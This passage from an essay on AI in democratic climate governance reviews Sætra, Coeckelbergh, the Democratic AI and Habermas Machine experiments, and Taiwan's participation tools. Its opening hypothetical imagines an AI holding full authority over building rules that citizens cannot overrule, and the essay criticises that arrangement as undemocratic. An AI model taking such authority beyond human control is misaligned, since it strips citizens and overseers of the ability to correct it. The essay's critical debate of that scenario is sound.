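Suppose that an AI has full authority over building rules and abolishes the permit that households need for rooftop solar panels. The AI coerces or manipulates no one, and people have more negative freedom than before. But they had no say in the change and cannot overrule the AI, so the policy fails the democratic test.

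The capabilities approach complicates the solar case. If people must be able to take part in politics to be free, then a rule from an AI they cannot overrule takes away some of their freedom, even if they welcome the rule. The carbon app would still be a problem for freedom, however many people had voted for it.

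## What a democratic use of AI for climate policy would require

AI researchers often call a system democratic because people voted on something during its design. Sætra, Borgebund and Coeckelbergh objected to this use of the word in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms* (2022). They feared that people who come to think of democracy as a way of finding the most popular policy would see less reason to defend it and would accept technocracy more easily.

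They criticised the simulated tax economy and the Pittsburgh food charity, among other projects. Sætra had cited both in 2020 as signs that AI could make policy. He and his co-authors now wrote that letting people help to code a policy would be "a hollow form of democratization" without something more, such as deliberation.

### The policy that most players prefer

Their main example was a system called Democratic AI. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*, asked whether an AI could find a way of sharing money that most people would vote for. In each round of their game, four players receive coins and decide how many to put into a common fund, which then grows by 60%. One player always gets ten coins, and the other three each get the same amount, from two to ten. If the players share the fund equally, someone who puts in a coin gets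 only 0.4 coins back, so everyone is tempted to free-ride, as countries are with emissions.

The fund can be shared in other ways. Suppose a rich player contributes five of her ten coins, and each of the three others contributes both of his two. The fund grows from 11 coins to 17.6. An equal split gives everyone 4.4. Paying players in proportion to the number of coins they contribute gives the rich player 8 and the others 3.2 each. Paying them in proportion to the fraction of their coins they contribute gives her about 2.5 and the others about 5 each. The last rule gives the poorer players the most, but the rich player ends the round with 7.5 coins, when she would have had 10 if she had contributed nothing.

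Koster and colleagues trained the AI on simulated players that imitated how real people play and vote. New players then tried the AI's rule and a rival rule, and voted for one. The AI's rule won 66% of the votes against the equal split, 61% against payment by coins and 55% against payment by fraction. It also won 63% against human referees, who had practised for about an hour and earned £2 for every vote. The AI's rule resembled payment by fraction, except that players who put in less than about half their coins got almost nothing back.

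So people may vote for a rule that punishes free-riders, which is mildly encouraging for climate agreements. But the players were strangers with a few pounds at stake, and in the most unequal groups the AI's rule had no reliable advantage over payment by fraction.

Koster and colleagues also wrote that their results did not support "AI government", and cited Sætra's 2020 paper in connection with that idea. They wanted a tool for designing policies that elected representatives would put into effect. The disagreement is smaller than it first appears, because both sides reject government by AI. They differ over whether a majority's preference is enough to make a policy democratic.

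### Four theories of what a majority leaves out

Suppose an AI finds that 60% of voters prefer a climate plan that closes a country's coal mines within three years. Coeckelbergh and Sætra draw on four accounts of democracy, each of which suggests something the AI has missed.

The economist Joseph Schumpeter saw democracy as a competition between leaders for the people's vote, in which leaders govern well because they want to win the next election. An algorithm can't lose office for adopting the mining plan, as a party can.

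The political scientist Robert Dahl stressed the role of organised groups. Miners, for example, could bargain for pensions and retraining through their union, but not through a tally of their individual preferences.

In deliberative democracy, citizens reason together and may change their minds. Some of the 60% might prefer a slower closure after hearing from the miners. An algorithm that adds up people's existing preferences gives them no chance to do this. Koster's players could learn from playing under both rules, but the game had no stage for discussing those rules.

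The political theorist Chantal Mouffe thinks that some conflicts cannot and should not be reconciled, and that emotion and identity belong in politics. A miner whose family has worked underground for generations may never accept a climate plan, and a democracy should treat him as a legitimate opponent.

These theories show that democracy is more than majority rule, but they don't combine into a standard that a government could apply. Schumpeter leaves most of the governing to politicians, and Mouffe distrusts the consensus that many deliberative theorists hope for. If ministers chose between several AI-written plans and then faced an election, that might satisfy Schumpeter but none of the other theorists. The comment's practical advice leans towards deliberation, since it urges developers to explore how AI might help people understand one another.

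### Reaching agreement without meeting

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI mediator in experiments with 5,734 participants. The Google DeepMind team included several of the people behind Democratic AI. They named the mediator the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, the German philosopher whose work inspired much deliberative theory.

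*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) explains how one AI mediation system works. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system combines these predictions using the Schulze method, a voting rule that picks the statement that would beat every other one head to head, if there is one. Members rank the leading statements and criticise the winner in writing. The system then drafts revisions, and the members choose between the original winner and the best revision. The process takes about 15 minutes per question.

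In discussions of topics including climate change, participants preferred an AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators in 56% of cases, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. Groups were less divided afterwards, unlike groups without a mediator, and a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people produced similar results. But human mediators increased agreement by about as much as the AI did, according to a summary titled *Habermas Machine*. The AI's clearest advantage was speed, since it wrote in seconds what took people several minutes.

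Sætra objected that the participants had never met. He wrote in *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM, that finding consensus by machine, without human interaction, cannot reasonably count as deliberation. He thinks friction between people is an important part of democracy because it helps them see what others value. The experiment measured agreement but not whether participants came to trust or respect one another. He also worried that people who see the AI as neutral will examine its statements less critically.

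In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, the designers accept this objection in part: a fully digital process may struggle to build trust and empathy. But they also point out that people may be more honest when nobody can judge them. In surveys after the sessions, participants often said they had learned about other viewpoints, and almost never said they had felt unwanted pressure to adopt one. This partly answers Sætra, but someone can learn what an opponent thinks without coming to respect her more.

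Their better argument concerns the people left out. A citizens' assembly may teach 100 members to respect each other, but a carbon tax affects millions who did not take part. The designers suggest that 1,000 people could deliberate at 100 virtual tables of ten, and the machine would then search for agreement between tables and later between clusters of tables. They have not shown that this works, since their experiments used groups of no more than five. They warn that larger groups might get short, bland statements, and that it is already hard to check whether a statement fairly reflects 1,000 opinions.

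Somebody also has to choose the questions. Palomo Hernández points out in *Towards Automating Deliberation?* that a language model generated the candidate questions for the Habermas Machine, and that the designers removed those likely to provoke offensive comments. Choosing the questions is a considerable power in climate policy, because a group that has to answer "Should we tax flights?" may never discuss whether to build railways instead.

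AI can also help people who do talk to each other. Argyle, Bail and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, gave one person in a divisive online conversation an assistant that suggested ways to phrase messages, which the person could accept, change or ignore. The other person rated the conversation more highly, and both became more willing to let political opponents express their views. Neither changed their position on the policy. This is close to what Sætra wants from AI, but it would not give a government a way to reach a decision on a power line.

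### From delegating means to defending the process

In 2020, Sætra argued that AI could choose policies if citizens democratically set society's values and goals. He has since put more emphasis on what people gain from making policy themselves. In *Opportunities and potential pitfalls of AI-supported democracy*, he still thinks AI could help identify effective climate policies. But he adds that deliberation matters because citizens who meet become curious about each other's odd preferences and try to understand them. He therefore thinks AI should "facilitate deliberation, not replace it".

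Sætra goes further in Pondering AI's *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, a 2025 interview about his book *How to Save Democracy from AI*, which had not yet appeared in English. He says that people keep re-establishing a society's goals through the "messy process of democracy", so no one can hand those goals to an efficient system as a fixed target. An AI could optimise an indicator such as emissions, but citizens would lose what they learn by negotiating what to optimise. He also fears that people who let AI read, summarise and write for them will get worse at following a long argument and at making one that others can accept.

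This is consistent with the 2020 paper, which made democratic control over goals a condition of AI technocracy, but it makes that condition much harder to meet. If people discover their goals partly by arguing about means, as they might with the two emissions packages, a society that lets a machine choose the means also loses much of its ability to set goals.

The later view is therefore best read as one of the stronger defences that Sætra has said democracy may need. If this view is right, the case for AI technocracy fails wherever people dispute the goals, as they do in most of climate policy. AI could still be used to balance an electricity grid.

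One weakness, which Sætra himself identified in 2020, is that few citizens take much part in politics. Someone who only votes every four years doesn't learn much from the process. He says in the interview that direct participation works best in towns and cities, where people can learn skills to use at higher levels. But the most important climate decisions are often national or international.

Sætra also thinks it is a short step from the Habermas Machine to a "digital twin" that represents a person in politics while the person does something else. *Habermolt* (2026), subtitled "Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives", explores this step because AI mediators reduce the mediator's work but not that of participants, who still have to read, write and come back. Sætra accepts that such systems could represent more people, and that users might switch their twin off and vote themselves.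 He worries that whoever builds the system decides how to turn political questions into numbers and how to combine the answers, and can shape the outcome through either choice.

### Voice against speed

All of this takes time, and the case for technocracy rests partly on the claim that democracies are too slow. Cortez (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence, Climate Change and Innovative Democratic Governance*, calls this a dilemma of voice versus speed. A country that wants to run on wind and solar power needs long power lines. If it listens to every community along the route, some may hold out, but if it doesn't, its decision will have less legitimacy.

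Cortez cites Schaffer and colleagues, who found that climate policy in six wealthy countries responds to what the public wants. Cortez also cites Escher and Walter-Rogg, who studied many countries from 1990 to 2020 and found that civil society participation lowers carbon dioxide emissions in democracies, but only in the long run. Supporters of democracy and supporters of technocracy can both use the second result, since participation seems to help the climate but may be slow to do so.

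Neither finding shows whether democracies cut emissions more slowly than autocracies. A fair test would have to compare countries with similar wealth and energy resources. Even if autocracies were faster, that would be weak evidence for AI technocracy, because people run autocracies, often for their own benefit.

Cortez hopes that digital tools can ease the dilemma, and gives Taiwan as an example. At its yearly presidential hackathon, members of the public help choose which sustainability projects get government support. Each person has 99 credits, and casting *n* votes for a project takes *n*² credits. Nine votes for one project use 81 credits and leave 18 for others, while ten votes would take 100, which is just over the limit. People can therefore show how strongly they feel about a project, but they also have a reason to consider projects other than a friend's. In 2021, four of the five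 winning projects concerned climate or the environment.

Taiwan also uses Polis, an online platform that gathers opinions on planned regulations. People post short statements and vote on other people's, but they cannot reply, which helps prevent quarrels. The software groups people who vote alike, and only statements with support in every group go on the agenda that officials must consider. More than half of Taiwan's 24 million people have taken part in at least one of its digital participation schemes.

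These tools show that consulting many people need not be slow. They are less useful for the power line. A village that loses its view has much more at stake than someone voting on hackathon projects, and a statement that every group supports ("protect the landscape where possible") may not determine the route. Polis also lacks the direct exchange that Sætra values, although Taiwan uses it alongside other channels for discussion.

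The American system for allocating donated kidneys shows that members of the public can help set the weights inside an algorithm, which many would regard as a technical matter, but also that this can take a long time. In the early 2000s, many Americans thought the system was unfair to older patients, among others. Patients, experts and advocates argued over the trade-offs and eventually produced an algorithm that weighs ten variables, which doctors and patient groups widely praised. The designers of the Habermas Machine use this case to show the value of public deliberation, and add that the process took 20 years. A climate plan that took as long would not be ready until the late 2040s, too late for any country that has promised net zero by 2050.

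### Keeping AI within bounds

AI could also weaken democracy without taking any decision away from elected politicians. *Anticipating the Challenges of AI in Climate Governance* (Machen and Pearce, 2025) describes three ways this might happen. The paper cites Coeckelbergh and Sætra's 2023 article for the idea that the present may be a critical juncture.

AI narrows the options before politicians see them. A system that searches for the best farming method by yield and carbon may leave out what farmers know about their land, because nobody has turned that knowledge into data. Systems trained on past data also tend to favour the status quo.

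AI may also narrow the range of people who take part in climate policy. Machen and Pearce observe that computer models have shifted influence from scientists such as atmospheric physicists and field ecologists towards modellers and statisticians, and they expect AI to add to this shift. Being able to ask a chatbot about climate science does not give the public a say in policy.

The third danger is that AI weakens accountability by spreading responsibility among developers, officials and machines. Machen and Pearce compare this with a state of emergency, in which a government takes extra powers that are supposed to end and people know who holds them. AI, however, can enter everyday administration in the name of the climate emergency with no one clearly responsible and no end date.

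Machen and Pearce predict most of these harms based on other fields, as their title suggests, and have not measured them in climate policy. But some have precedents. In 2020, the British government used a statistical model to grade school-leavers whose exams it had cancelled, and it backed down after students protested.

Coeckelbergh and Sætra propose four principles for a limited use of AI. Developers should build it for specific areas and treat it as one source of knowledge among many. Its findings should inform political debate among experts and the public, with room for lasting disagreement. Both groups should be able to challenge the values built into it. Governments should respect knowledge that is hard to quantify.

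An AI might recommend which coastal villages a country should protect from the rising sea. Under these principles, it would be a tool for planning flood defences, and ministers would also hear from engineers and fishermen. Villagers could dispute its conclusions and ask why it counts the price of a house and not the number of people living in it. They could also bring up the graveyard, which has no market value. The principles don't specify who decides if the dispute is never resolved. A government that wants to hear people out and still act quickly would probably need to add a deadline, after which an elected body makes the decision and is accountable for it.

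Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Artificial intelligence, the common good, and the democratic deficit in AI governance*, also sees a "democracy deficit" in how AI itself is currently governed, including a tendency to deny that the issue is political and to take a technocratic shortcut. Almost everyone agrees that AI should serve the common good, but what that means is partly a matter for further deliberation. Drawing on the republican tradition in political theory, he wants citizens and users to deliberate about the common good and help ensure that AI serves it.

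Few villagers with jobs and children could examine a flood model in their spare time. Organisations of the kind Dahl had in mind could do some of this work for them. A farmers' union or an environmental charity can pay someone to study the model, provided the government gives them access to it.
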